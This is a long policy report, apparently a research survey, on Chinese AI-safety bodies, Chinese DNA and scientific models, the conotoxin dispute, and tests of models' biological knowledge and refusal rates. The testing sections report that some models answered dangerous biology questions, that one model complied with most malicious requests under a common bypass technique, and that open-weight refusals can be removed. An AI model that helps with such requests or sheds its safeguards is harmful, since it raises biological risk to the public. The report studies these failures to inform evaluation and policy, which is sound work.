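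Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research bodies under the industry ministry (MIIT). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of the network, based on dozens of interviews and a survey of Chinese documents. It traces the network to several years of work by a small group of scientists and policy experts, including Yao, Zeng, Fu Ying and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises the State Council. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai had been competing to become the official institute, and a network let the government avoid choosing between them.

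The association's leaders say they have government support, and Singer and colleagues find this credible but can't establish its exact relationship with the government. The association lists a phone number and an address at Tsinghua. It doesn't test models itself, unlike the British and American institutes, which have tested models for dangerous biological abilities. Some of its members, including the Shanghai laboratory, do run such tests, so a foreign institute that wants to compare results would probably need to talk to the member rather than the association.

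CnAISDA has no known biology programme of its own, and Singer and colleagues do not include the Tianjin centre among its core institutions. Adding the centre would clearly improve the association. Its AI experts can judge whether a model's answers are fluent and consistent, but it also needs people who can judge whether a biological answer would work.

### Concordia AI is not a state body

Foreign readers often learn about these institutions from Concordia AI, which is a social enterprise, not a government institution, although some may mistake it for one. Its founder, Brian Tse, doesn't speak for China. Singer and colleagues credit Concordia AI with convening discussions on AI safety in China and describe it simply as a "Beijing-based organization".

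Concordia AI does work closely with state-backed institutions. Its *Special Edition* (2025) notes that it held its own safety forum at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, an event with strong political backing. At the same conference in July 2026, it launched a new version of its platform for monitoring risks from advanced models, according to the archive of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. A group that regularly takes part in such events needs the authorities' goodwill, so its public criticism of Beijing is likely to be careful. Its newsletter has still pointed out gaps, such as the omission of dangerous biological abilities from the standard for generative AI.

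Concordia's most relevant project on biology is a working group on how to test AI models for dangerous biological abilities. It runs the group with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and takes technical advice from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Experts from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States are to compare their methods, agree on terms and set a minimum standard for reporting results.

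If a Chinese laboratory gives a model search tools and an American laboratory does not, the same model may get two different scores. Officials could then conclude that one country's model is more dangerous when only the test differed. A common reporting format would let officials see why the scores differed. The group's recommendations will be voluntary and can be used without a treaty.

### Access and influence

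The table sets out who supervises each body and what is known about its work and influence.

| Body | Supervisor | Funding | Public work on AI and biology | Evidence of policy influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin biosecurity centre | Tianjin University, under the Education Ministry | State grants for synthetic biology | Director signed a statement on the subject | Drafted a code that China submitted to the BWC |
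| CISS | Tsinghua University, under the Education Ministry | Unclear | Podcast episode in August 2026 | Headed by a former vice foreign minister; no rule traced to it |
| Zeng Yi's group | CAS, under the State Council | Mainly public | Co-led a framework that covers CBRN misuse | Seats on national and Beijing committees |
| China CDC's laboratories | Health authorities | Public budget and state grants | Disease forecasting, not misuse | Advises the health system; none known on AI |
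| Development Research Center | State Council | Public budget | Article on both routes to harm, 2024 | Direct line to the cabinet; effect of the article unknown |
| CnAISDA | Unclear | Unclear | None of its own; some members test models | Represents China abroad; domestic effect uncertain |
| Concordia AI | None (non-state) | No known state funding | Working group with NTI | Works with state-backed bodies; influence assumed |

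Only the first row shows a body's own text becoming a government proposal. The other rows mostly show that an expert sits on a committee, used to hold office or works for a body that reports to the cabinet. Such access makes influence possible, but it doesn't show that a minister read the advice, agreed with it and changed something as a result.

Even Tianjin's influence is clearer abroad than at home. Neither the meeting report nor the centre's 2018 profile states that Sun and Zhang helped to shape the Biosecurity Law, although they were speaking about gaps in Chinese regulation a year before the legislature passed it.

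Concern about AI and biology seems to have reached China's regulators, though it is unclear how. On 10 September 2026 Concordia AI published a brief headlined "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". However, the government's arms control white paper of November 2025 mentions AI in its chemical section but not in its biological section, as Concordia points out. Chinese government bodies have mentioned the biological risk elsewhere, so Concordia suggests that officials may have wanted to advertise China's leading part in a workshop on AI and chemical safety. If so, the choice of subject reflected China's diplomatic record more than the size of the risk.

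### Working channels or representatives?

Sceptics have good evidence that these bodies mainly represent China abroad. CnAISDA debuted in Paris, mainly deals with foreign counterparts, and cannot impose requirements on Chinese developers. Singer and colleagues think the government backs it largely to take part in global talks. They proposed the July 2025 World AI Conference as an early test of the network's influence at home, asking whether concrete commitments would follow. The Action Plan issued there called for testing and evaluation but did not assign anyone to do it. The Tianjin centre fits the same pattern in some ways, since the Foreign Ministry presented it in Geneva almost as soon as it opened and its best-known product is named after a Chinese city.

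But representatives can also do useful work, as the Guidelines best show. China gained prestige from them, and scientists gained a code that an American centre had helped to write and both governments had supported. The AI experts also seem sincere, because they say the same things in China. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao told the audience that without action "we are going to be eliminated". Singer and colleagues say only that there are signs in a 2025 speech by Xi that the group behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership.

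The two views differ most on what happens after an international meeting. The sceptics are right about any meeting that leads only to a published statement. But a meeting reduces the risk a little, even if no law changes, when participants change how a laboratory tests its models or reviews a paper. The working group on biological tests could do this fairly soon, because the people who run the tests can adopt a better method themselves.

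Such contacts could also be useful in an emergency. Suppose researchers at an American laboratory found that a popular Chinese open-weight model gave unusually good help with a dangerous pathogen. They could ask someone in Tianjin to check the biology and someone in Shanghai to repeat the test, and the group might agree on the facts within days. None of them could order the developer to withdraw the model, so they would still have to persuade a ministry to act.

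## Which state-backed institutions build AI for biology?

Provincial laboratories, institutes under ministries and state universities all build AI for biology in China, often together with private companies. The best-documented systems analyze DNA, and anyone can download them. Their developers offer them as tools for medicine, microbiology and breeding. These developers rarely describe any step to keep dangerous pathogen data out of training, but most Western developers don't either.

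### The plans and the money

The government wants biology to become a much larger industry and wants AI to speed up the research. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 covers six fields, starting with science and technology (State Council, 2025). Under the plan, officials are supposed to support large scientific models and shared scientific data sets, and to develop AI alongside biomanufacturing, the use of living cells to make chemicals, materials and food.

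The plan's headline targets, which have little to do with biology, are for smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. In November 2025, health officials added a more relevant goal, for AI to assist diagnosis in nearly all local clinics by 2030, but it concerns medical care rather than biological research. The State Council named opaque models, false answers and discrimination by algorithms as safety risks, but did not mention biological misuse.

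China's legislature approved the Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 on 12 March 2026. *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for American lawmakers, describes the plan as a high-level document that guides other Chinese policies. According to China Daily (2026), the plan gives priority to "strategic emerging industries", including biomedicine, and lists biomanufacturing separately among "future industries", with quantum technology and brain-computer interfaces.

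The Chinese text in Hubei Daily (2026) promises future industries a system for increasing investment and sharing risk, as well as national research institutes and pilot projects. It also promises legislation on biomedicine and experiments with "sandbox" regulation, in which companies test a product under supervision before the full rules apply. A sandbox would be a sensible place to test whether a biological model could be misused, although the passage is mainly about helping new industries grow.

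Published spending figures are too broad to show what China spends on biological AI. IEA's *15th Five Year Plan* (2026) gives a target of more than 7% growth in research and development spending, which covers everything from computer chips to nuclear fusion. Five-year plans set priorities and leave most budgets to ministries, provinces and state funds. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the government has pledged "extraordinary measures" for AI and other advanced technologies.

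Local governments already promote biological AI as an achievement. Shanghai's science and technology commission, STCSM, included a crop-breeding system called "Fengdeng Gene Scientist" in a timeline of advances that also lists the navy's new aircraft carrier. STCSM described the system as the world's first for autonomous scientific discovery in breeding.

### Genos, a model of human DNA

Genos is the most fully described of these systems. BGI-Research and Zhejiang Lab launched it at a genomics conference in Hangzhou on 23 October 2025, according to BGI's *Genos* (2025). Zhejiang Lab is a state-backed laboratory that the provincial government founded in 2017 with Zhejiang University and Alibaba. BGI is a private genomics company in Shenzhen, but it operates China's national gene bank.

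Zhejiang Lab and BGI have launched Genos-10B, an AI model that Hangzhou's city website presents as a way to study DNA that does not code for proteins (eHangzhou, *Zhejiang Lab, BGI launch Genos-10B to decode genome's 'dark matter'*, 2026). Such DNA makes up more than 98% of the human genome. Much of it helps control when genes switch on, but scientists understand it poorly.

Genos learned by predicting the next letter in a stretch of DNA, much as a chatbot's underlying model learns to predict the next word. It can take in up to a million letters at once, which helps because the DNA that controls a gene can be far from the gene itself. Its training data came from 636 genomes, made up of two from each of 317 people (one inherited from each parent) and two standard reference genomes (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *Genos*).

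The model comes in two sizes, with 1.2 billion and 10 billion parameters. Both contain eight specialist sub-networks and use two for each letter, so the larger version uses only about 2.9 billion parameters at a time. Lin and colleagues describe training stages that add up to about 4 trillion letters, but the model page *Genos 10B* gives 2.2 trillion for the larger version.

Researchers can use Genos to find working parts of the genome, predict how a mutation outside a gene changes the gene's activity, and generate new sequences. Lin and colleagues, who developed Genos, report that it beat leading models on important tests of human genomics in their own evaluation.

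A model trained only on human DNA raises more questions about genetic privacy than about pathogens. But the developers keep extending it:

- Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conditional Computation*, added a module called Gengram, which lets the model look up short, recurring DNA patterns instead of working them out each time. They report improvements of up to 14% on some tasks.
- BGI's *New Genos Models Simulate How DNA Mutations and Cell States Shape Gene* (2026) announced two versions that predict how mutations and the state of a cell alter gene activity.
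- Zhejiang Lab's *Genos-10B* page lists a second version of the large model, trained with "additional human and non-human genomes".

The non-human genomes in Genos's training data matter most for biosecurity. Genomes from plants and farm animals would change little, but those from viruses that infect people would make the model a greater biosecurity concern. Zhejiang Lab publishes Genos under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, including commercially.

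### Genos-m, a model of microbes

In June 2026, BGI and Zhejiang Lab introduced Genos-m, a model of the microbes that live in and on people. It is more relevant to biological risk than their earlier work. BGI (2026) reports that they trained it on about 1.2 trillion letters of DNA from 69,056 species. About a third of the data came from genomes that the team assembled from human gut samples. The rest came from public genomes of microbes, including phages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

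Genos-m has 4.7 billion parameters but uses only about 330 million at a time, so it can read fairly long pieces of DNA on a consumer graphics card. It mainly turns a gene, a genome or a whole gut sample into a list of numbers that other software can compare. The team added this information to an existing method for telling colorectal cancer patients from healthy people, which made the method usefully more accurate but still far from a finished medical test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average score rose from 0.86 to 0.89 within the groups studied, and from 0.72 to 0.77 when the method moved from one group to another.

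Genos-m also outperformed the models BGI compared it with at recognising antibiotic resistance genes, scoring 0.99 on the same scale. BGI suggests using it to identify resistance and virulence in pathogens. Hospitals and disease control agencies need that ability, but it is closer to dangerous knowledge than anything Genos does with human DNA.

*Genos-m*, the download page for BGI-HangzhouAI's model, lists no viruses that infect people among the training sources. It does list bacteria from the human respiratory tract and a reference collection that aims to cover all known bacterial species, which would normally include those that cause serious disease. The page does not mention removing such species or restricting use beyond the terms of the Apache licence.

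### Farming and general science

The agriculture ministry's research system has also helped build a DNA model. *GENERator* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists affiliations with Alibaba Cloud, a genomics institute of the Chinese Academy of Agricultural Sciences and the University of Science and Technology of China, among others. One of the groups involved works on designing pig genomes for breeding.

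GENERator's first version has 1.2 billion parameters and can process up to about 98,000 letters of DNA at a time. It was trained on 386 billion letters of DNA from eukaryotes, organisms such as animals, plants and fungi whose cells have a nucleus. It is designed to generate DNA sequences as well as analyze them. Its developers tested whether it could produce functional-looking genes for known families of proteins, and stretches of DNA that raise or lower a gene's activity. The model's weights are public.

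The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, another state-backed body, released Intern-S1 in July 2025. It is a general model that handles text, images, chemical formulas and protein sequences. It has about 241 billion parameters, and the laboratory trained it further on 5 trillion units of data, about half of them scientific. In February 2026 the laboratory released a successor, Intern-S1-Pro, with about a trillion parameters. The weights of both models are public. These models combine the two routes to biological risk because a user with little training can ask them about a protein in ordinary language.

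This laboratory also studies the dangers. The CISS podcast on AI and biology discussed the laboratory's testing project, Intern-BioBreaker, and its use of "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should not cross. A laboratory that both builds and tests scientific models can find problems early, but it has to be willing to delay its own releases.

Other state-backed institutions also work on proteins. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for instance, has published OpenComplex, open-source software that predicts the shapes of proteins and RNA.

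### Pathogen data in Chinese and Western models

The obvious Western model to compare with these is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, released in February 2025 with Stanford University and other partners. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* says the team was sharing the training data, code and weights, so Evo 2 is at least as open as the Chinese models. The difference is that its developers deliberately left viruses that infect humans and similar organisms out of the training data, as Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* explains.

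| DNA model | Training data | Largest version | Why human viruses are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genos (2025) | Human genomes | 10 billion parameters | The model is about human DNA |
| Genos-m (2026) | Bacteria, similar single-celled microbes, phages | 4.7 billion | The model is about other microbes |
| GENERator (2025) | Animals, plants, fungi and other eukaryotes | 1.2 billion | The model is about eukaryotes |
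| Evo 2 (2025) | All domains of life, and phages | 40 billion | The developers removed them for safety |

In practice, the first versions of all four models learned little or nothing from human viruses. For the Chinese models, this resulted from the developers' choice of subject, which can change in a new version, as it already has in Genos-10B-v2. With a stated policy, the next team would know what to leave out. Evo 2's policy covers viruses but not disease-causing bacteria, so Genos-m is no less cautious than Evo 2 about bacteria.

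Removing data also offers limited protection once a model is public. Üsküdar University in Istanbul, summarising an article in the journal *Nature*, reports that two studies recovered some of the abilities Evo 2's developers had tried to leave out. One of the developers replied that this was unsurprising and that open release helps security research. Removing the data still makes misuse harder, because recovering the abilities takes extra work and expertise.

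Evo 2's safeguards are also unusual among Western models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, found safeguards on only about 3% of the more than 350 biological models it surveyed. Some Western developers instead restrict who can use a model. OpenAI plans to offer GPT-Rosalind only to verified researchers, and the vaccine coalition CEPI plans similar limits for its pandemic preparedness system. Neither the Chinese models described here nor most Western academic models have such limits.

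In August 2026 Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported on the American researchers who had used Evo models to design complete phages. The team made 285 of the designs, and 16 worked, according to Engadget's *AI is now making new viruses*. The researchers had excluded anything that could infect humans, animals, plants or fungi. The newspaper's headline carried a biosecurity warning, and the article included the team's advice to exclude sensitive viral sequences from training and to consult safety experts throughout such a project. This advice is close to what TC260 had recommended for weapons data in 2024.

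### The military medical academy

The Academy of Military Medical Sciences (AMMS) is the Chinese armed forces' main medical research body and part of the Academy of Military Sciences. It is best known abroad for developing a COVID-19 vaccine with the company CanSino. Some of its scientists also publish ordinary academic work on AI. In 2020, for example, a team at its radiation medicine institute published DeepHiC, a system that sharpens low-resolution maps of how DNA folds inside a cell. Geneticists anywhere could use it, and the team made the code public.

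In December 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the Academy of Military Medical Sciences (AMMS) and 11 of its institutes, saying they used biotechnology to support the Chinese military, including "purported brain-control weaponry". The department did not publish the intelligence behind this claim, which was not about AI-designed pathogens. The State Department has separately accused Chinese military medical institutions of researching toxins with possible weapons uses. Beijing denies this accusation.

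Analysts also quote a 2015 essay in which He Fuchu, then the academy's president, wrote that biotechnology would become a new "strategic commanding height" in military affairs. The essay is evidence that a senior officer thought the field important for war, but he could have meant protecting soldiers from disease, treating wounds or offensive uses. It doesn't show which projects received money.

None of this establishes that AMMS uses AI to develop weapons. The published papers can't rule it out either, since a military laboratory would not publish that kind of work. A paper like DeepHiC is good evidence of skill in analysing DNA, which every serious military medical service would want.

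### The conotoxin dispute

The best-known accusation against a Chinese biological AI project involves a civilian university and conotoxins, small proteins in the venom of marine cone snails that can disrupt the nervous system. Some conotoxins can kill a person, and the venom has no known antidote. Others have medical uses, and doctors have treated severe chronic pain with a drug based on one since 2004.

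In 2024 Chinese researchers published an AI system that designs new conotoxins. According to Üsküdar University, *Nature* later obtained private correspondence in which a senior US official described the study as a potential biosecurity risk. The official was particularly concerned that the researchers had built the system on an open-source protein model from American scientists.

Weiwei Xue, a computational chemist at Chongqing University who co-wrote the paper, called the criticism unfair. He said the work was meant to develop drugs and that laboratory tests had produced some conotoxins with medical potential. He accepted that people should consider possible misuse, but pointed out that turning a design into a real molecule takes advanced expertise and expensive equipment.

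Xue's defense of his group's purpose largely did not address the official's worry about what someone else might do with the method. Purpose matters a great deal in judging whether a laboratory is making weapons. The BWC takes it into account by banning toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, while leaving room for medical research. Xue's account is plausible, since drug companies were interested in conotoxins long before modern AI.

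The purpose a tool was built for matters much less in deciding whether to publish it, because the next user may have a different one. A reviewer would need to know how well the system distinguishes a medicine from a poison, how many of its designs work, and what it adds to biologists' existing methods. Brian Hie, a computational biologist at Stanford, says of the field in general that the mutation techniques biologists have used for decades carry similar risks. If the Chinese system is only slightly better than those techniques, publishing it did little harm, even if the word "toxin" sounds alarming.

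The official's point about the American model is weaker than it appears. If that model supplies most of the ability, anyone could build a similar system, and the important decision was the American one to release the model. If the Chinese team added most of the ability, the study deserves the scrutiny, but the underlying model's origin matters less. The official's full reasoning isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which case the official had in mind.

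The possible scale of harm also matters, because a virus can spread from person to person, while a toxin harms only the people exposed to it. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, considers the design of toxins and other molecules separately from the modification of existing pathogens. Reviewers who grouped both under "AI bioweapons" would probably be too strict with Xue's project or too lenient with a project on influenza.

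The official's reported concern about "biosecurity risk" was about possible misuse of a published method, and would apply equally to the same paper from a university in Zurich or Boston. Some of the press coverage went well beyond that concern. GeekWeek's *Toksyny z generatora AI. Chiny opracowały potencjalną broń biologiczną*, a Polish article, said in its headline that China had developed a potential biological weapon, and speculated that the country might be interested in the toxins' offensive uses.

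Xue's strongest argument is that the molecules are difficult to make, but that difficulty depends partly on the companies that supply DNA. Üsküdar University reports that China accounts for more than 30% of the world's DNA synthesis orders. Weiwen Zhang of the Tianjin biosecurity centre says the government recommends but does not require that suppliers screen these orders. A screening requirement would strengthen Xue's argument and hinder a less scrupulous user without stopping Xue's pain research.

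## What have tests of Chinese models' biological knowledge found?

By mid-2025 the leading Chinese language models could outscore human specialists on a widely used test of hazardous biological knowledge. They also answered many dangerous questions they should have refused. American models had at least as much of this knowledge but generally refused more often. These results don't show that a person with a Chinese model would get closer to making a weapon than a person with a search engine. When researchers made a similar comparison with beginners in a real laboratory, AI models made little measurable difference.

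### How the tests work

In a knowledge test, biologists write questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions, many of them about why an experiment has gone wrong. It includes images and covers practical knowledge that researchers usually learn in the lab. Testers often compare models with human specialists, although each specialist may have answered only some of the questions. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, knowledge tests are the only tests of biological risk whose results outsiders can easily compare across companies and over time.

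A refusal test measures how often a model turns down requests that a responsible model should refuse. A high score is not always a good result, because a model could earn it by refusing every question about viruses.

In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with an AI model or with the internet alone, give everyone the same tasks and compare how many in each group succeed. The difference between the groups is called uplift. These trials take months, so newer models are often available by the time the results appear.

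Knowledge and refusal scores can be combined. In the table, which uses invented numbers, testers put 100 dangerous questions to two models.

| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it could answer correctly | 90 | 60 |
| Share of requests it refuses | 95% | 20% |
| Correct answers it gives | 4.5 | 48 |
| Correct answers if someone removes the refusals | 90 | 60 |

The third row is the first multiplied by the share of requests each model doesn't refuse (90 × 0.05 and 60 × 0.80), assuming each model refuses easy and hard questions equally often. Model A is much safer as long as its refusals work, but it is the more dangerous model once they are removed.

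Model B's 48 correct answers don't measure uplift. If a patient person could find 45 of them online, the model has added three. Those three help only if they concern a step where the person would otherwise have been stuck, and only if the person can then carry out that step by hand. If a trial found that 6 in 100 volunteers finished the work with Model B and 6 in 100 finished without it, the uplift would be zero.

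Chinese safety tests have mostly focused on subjects other than biological knowledge. According to Concordia AI's summary, a report by CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, found that Chinese and foreign tests use similar methods. It also found that Chinese tests concentrate on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests concentrate on the dangers of advanced models and on malicious users.

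### The Shanghai laboratory's results

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory is the main exception. In 2025 it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. The framework sets out six stages for developers, from identifying risks to governing them inside the company. The laboratory says its work follows an "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety should improve as fast as capability, like a line rising at 45 degrees.

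The framework's yellow lines (early warnings) and red lines (unacceptable outcomes) divide models into three zones:

- In the green zone, a developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who uses the model.
- In the red zone, the developer should suspend development or release until the risk has fallen.

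Assessors classify a model by where people will use it, who might misuse it and what it can do. In biology, possible misusers range from novices working at home to organisations with hundreds of trained researchers.

Shanghai AI Lab published the first set of results in July 2025, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The lab tested 18 models, eight of them from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen). The table shows some of the biology scores. The last column applies the lab's own formula to its published figures.

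| Model (developer's country) | Finds errors in lab procedures (BioLP-Bench) | Fixes failed procedures (ProtocolQA) | Hazardous knowledge (WMDP-Biology) | Refuses blunt requests (HarmfulQA) | Refuses subtler requests (SOSBench) | Combined safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | 38.4% | 79.0% | 60.5% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 11.4% | 48.1% | 84.4% | 54.9% | 12.8% | 29 |
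| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | 20.9% | 76.9% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 50.4% | 40 |
| Qwen-3-32b (China) | 18.9% | 63.0% | 83.4% | 35.7% | 19.0% | 21 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (France) | 14.7% | 47.2% | 79.4% | 66.3% | 18.0% | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 405b (US) | 12.0% | 45.4% | 85.1% | 100% | 57.4% | 48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (US) | 30.3% | 73.2% | 87.1% | 89.9% | 95.6% | 53 |
| o4-mini (US) | 45.1% | 64.8% | 87.7% | 100% | 74.8% | 49 |

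The scores in the knowledge column are probably the least informative, though they look the most alarming. All 18 models beat the human specialists, including a small Qwen model that scored 73.5%. The human score comes from only two specialists, who worked without reference materials. Beating that score also doesn't show which models are more dangerous, since all of them did.

The two columns on laboratory procedures come closer to measuring practical help, and DeepSeek-R1, the best Chinese model, had mixed results on them. It came within about two points of the specialists on ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test. On BioLP-Bench, which requires finding and explaining a planted mistake, it succeeded about half as often as they did, while OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 beat them. To count as specialists, people needed only a relevant bachelor's degree and some hands-on experience.

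Chinese models compared worst with others on refusals. None of the eight Chinese models refused much more than half of the subtler requests, and most refused fewer than a third. But France's Mistral did no better, and one of Meta's Llama models refused only 38.7%. Letting a model reason at length before answering had no consistent effect. It cut Qwen-3-32b's refusals of blunt requests from 79.1% to 35.7% but raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's refusals of the subtler ones from 67.9% to 95.6%.

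The combined score is the average of four numbers: the model's error rate on hazardous knowledge, its error rate on predicting whether proteins are toxic, and its two refusal rates. Higher is safer, and the laboratory suggested a yellow line at about 55. Only two of the 18 models scored above it, Claude Sonnet 4 and the smallest Llama, and the Llama did so partly because it made more errors.

Under the formula, a model that knew everything and refused every dangerous request would score 50 and still fail the threshold. That is harsh on a model that stays on its developer's computers, where refusals are harder to remove, but it makes more sense for an open-weight model, whose refusals may not last.

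The laboratory said it could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. It said a stronger claim would need detailed study of how an attack might happen. It found no model in the red zone, and it called its yellow lines a preliminary reference.

The tests could have made the models look safer than they were. The laboratory gave the models no outside tools, made little effort to draw out their best performance and did not have access to the Virology Capabilities Test. It left out combinations of chatbots and biological AI models because no standard test for them existed. Exam scores could also overstate the danger. The laboratory acknowledged earlier studies in which models did well on exams but gave people no significant advantage over using the internet.

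Version 1.5 of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), published in February, does not update these scores. It covers hacking, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but not biology or chemistry. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), version 2.0 of the framework, which the laboratory and Concordia AI issued in July 2026, still sets red lines for biological risks. The laboratory also has Intern-BioBreaker, the biology testing project discussed on the CISS podcast.

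### Repeated monitoring and foreign tests

Each quarter, Concordia AI's monitoring platform runs the same tests on models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google. The tests cover the risks of hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. The platform is meant to show change over time. It also makes companies easier to compare than their own assessments do, because each company chooses its own tests. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which announced the first report, on the third quarter of 2025, calls it the first Chinese platform of its kind to focus on catastrophic risks.

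In May 2026 Concordia AI headlined its first-quarter results with the claim that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The first trend is encouraging for biology, since refusing to help with a weapon is a safeguard against misuse. But the claim covers several kinds of misuse and developers in several countries, so it doesn't show that Chinese models in particular had become better at refusing biological requests.

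Foreign governments have published more about Chinese models' hacking skills and general security than about their biological knowledge. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, R1, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The headline results did not include a separate biology figure. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a comparison of leading open-weight models with the most advanced closed ones, but it was about cyberattacks.

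The American evaluators had an interest in the result. The Commerce Department also runs the export controls on chips, and the Commerce Secretary used the evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But the result fits the one from Shanghai, where a state-backed laboratory with an interest in making Chinese models look good found that R1 answered about half of the subtler dangerous requests, even when testers used no special technique. The weakness is probably real, since testers with opposite interests both found it.

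Anthropic, a rival company, had made a stronger claim in February 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that DeepSeek had done worse than almost any other model Anthropic had tested at withholding rare information about biological weapons, though he did not think it was dangerous yet. He was describing the first version of R1, while the Shanghai laboratory tested an updated version from May that refused most blunt requests. DeepSeek may have improved the model in between, or Anthropic may have asked harder questions.

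In August 2025, OpenAI was deciding whether to release an open-weight model. It trained the model to be as good as possible at biological tasks, as a capable attacker might, and compared it with existing open models, including Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Kimi. OpenAI concluded that its model might add slightly to the biological abilities already available but would not greatly extend them. The best Chinese open models were already close in biological ability to the model OpenAI was about to release.

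These comparisons are now old for a field that moves this fast, and a score for DeepSeek-R1 is weak evidence of what a model from late 2026 knows. Newer reviews tend to grade companies instead of models. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers gave DeepSeek a failing grade for its safety practices. They also failed Elon Musk's xAI and France's Mistral, and called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". These grades don't measure biological knowledge, and a company with poor safety practices could still have a model that knows little about viruses.

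### From a good answer to a finished experiment

AI models help beginners with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. Accuracy was more than 17% with the models and about 5% without them, a ratio of roughly three and a half. The paper describes the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with the models and 0.167 without them. The exception was a test of long written answers about virology, on which the two groups did about equally well.

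Tasks of this kind end with a correct answer, but laboratory work also requires people to act on it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do this practical work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet alone while attempting a series of practical tasks that resemble steps in virus research. The participants had little laboratory experience, with average scores below 5 out of 30 on the trial's scale.

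In the trial, 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, or about four people compared with five. The difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that AI made people worse at the tasks. Very few beginners in either group completed the whole sequence.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also looked at each task separately. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five. In an analysis they made after seeing the data, they pooled these results and estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

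If 30 out of 100 beginners would succeed at a task with the internet alone, the central estimate of 1.4 implies that 42 would succeed with AI. The interval runs from 22, which would mean that AI got in the way, to 79, and the data are reasonably compatible with any number in that range. The interval is wide because 153 people is a small sample for measuring a modest effect, and because the tasks differed in difficulty and in how much AI seemed to help. The result therefore doesn't establish either "no uplift" or a 1.4-fold increase.

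The trial limits what anyone can infer from the Shanghai scores. By mid-2025 models could already outperform specialists on exams, yet beginners using models from that period gained little in the laboratory. A Chinese model's score of 86% on hazardous knowledge is therefore weak evidence that it would help a novice make anything. But the trial did not test what trained biologists gain, and they may be better at spotting a model's mistakes and using its good suggestions. It also can't show what the stronger models of 2026 would do.

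Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments rely too heavily on the idea that laboratory skill can't be learned from text. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemical work to build a bomb, and warn that poor benchmarks may create a false sense of security. The case is a fair reminder that average results from volunteers, who may give up after a few weeks, don't show what a fanatic with years to spare could do. It also shows that written instructions can be enough for some people. But the Norwegian worked with chemicals rather than living organisms and had no chatbot, so his case doesn't show that AI would have added anything to those instructions.

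### Should such models be open?

The refusal scores matter less for a model that anyone can download, because a skilled user can remove the refusals and post the altered version for unskilled people to use. Without any refusals, DeepSeek-R1's combined score on the Shanghai formula would fall from 40 to about 6. Tse and colleagues, from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a capable attacker could get out of it, rather than by how it behaves at release.

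They also want a lower threshold for concern for open models, since a developer can't monitor or withdraw downloaded copies. A level of biological skill that is acceptable in a closed model could therefore be too dangerous in an open one.

Z.AI nonetheless publishes its models, and its paper with Concordia AI makes the fullest case for doing so. Outside researchers can look for flaws that a developer missed or concealed. Some safety research requires access to a model's parameters. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data abroad, and programmers can adapt it to languages that large companies ignore. Open release also stops a few firms and countries from controlling the technology. This last argument is close to the Chinese government's own about equal rights to AI.

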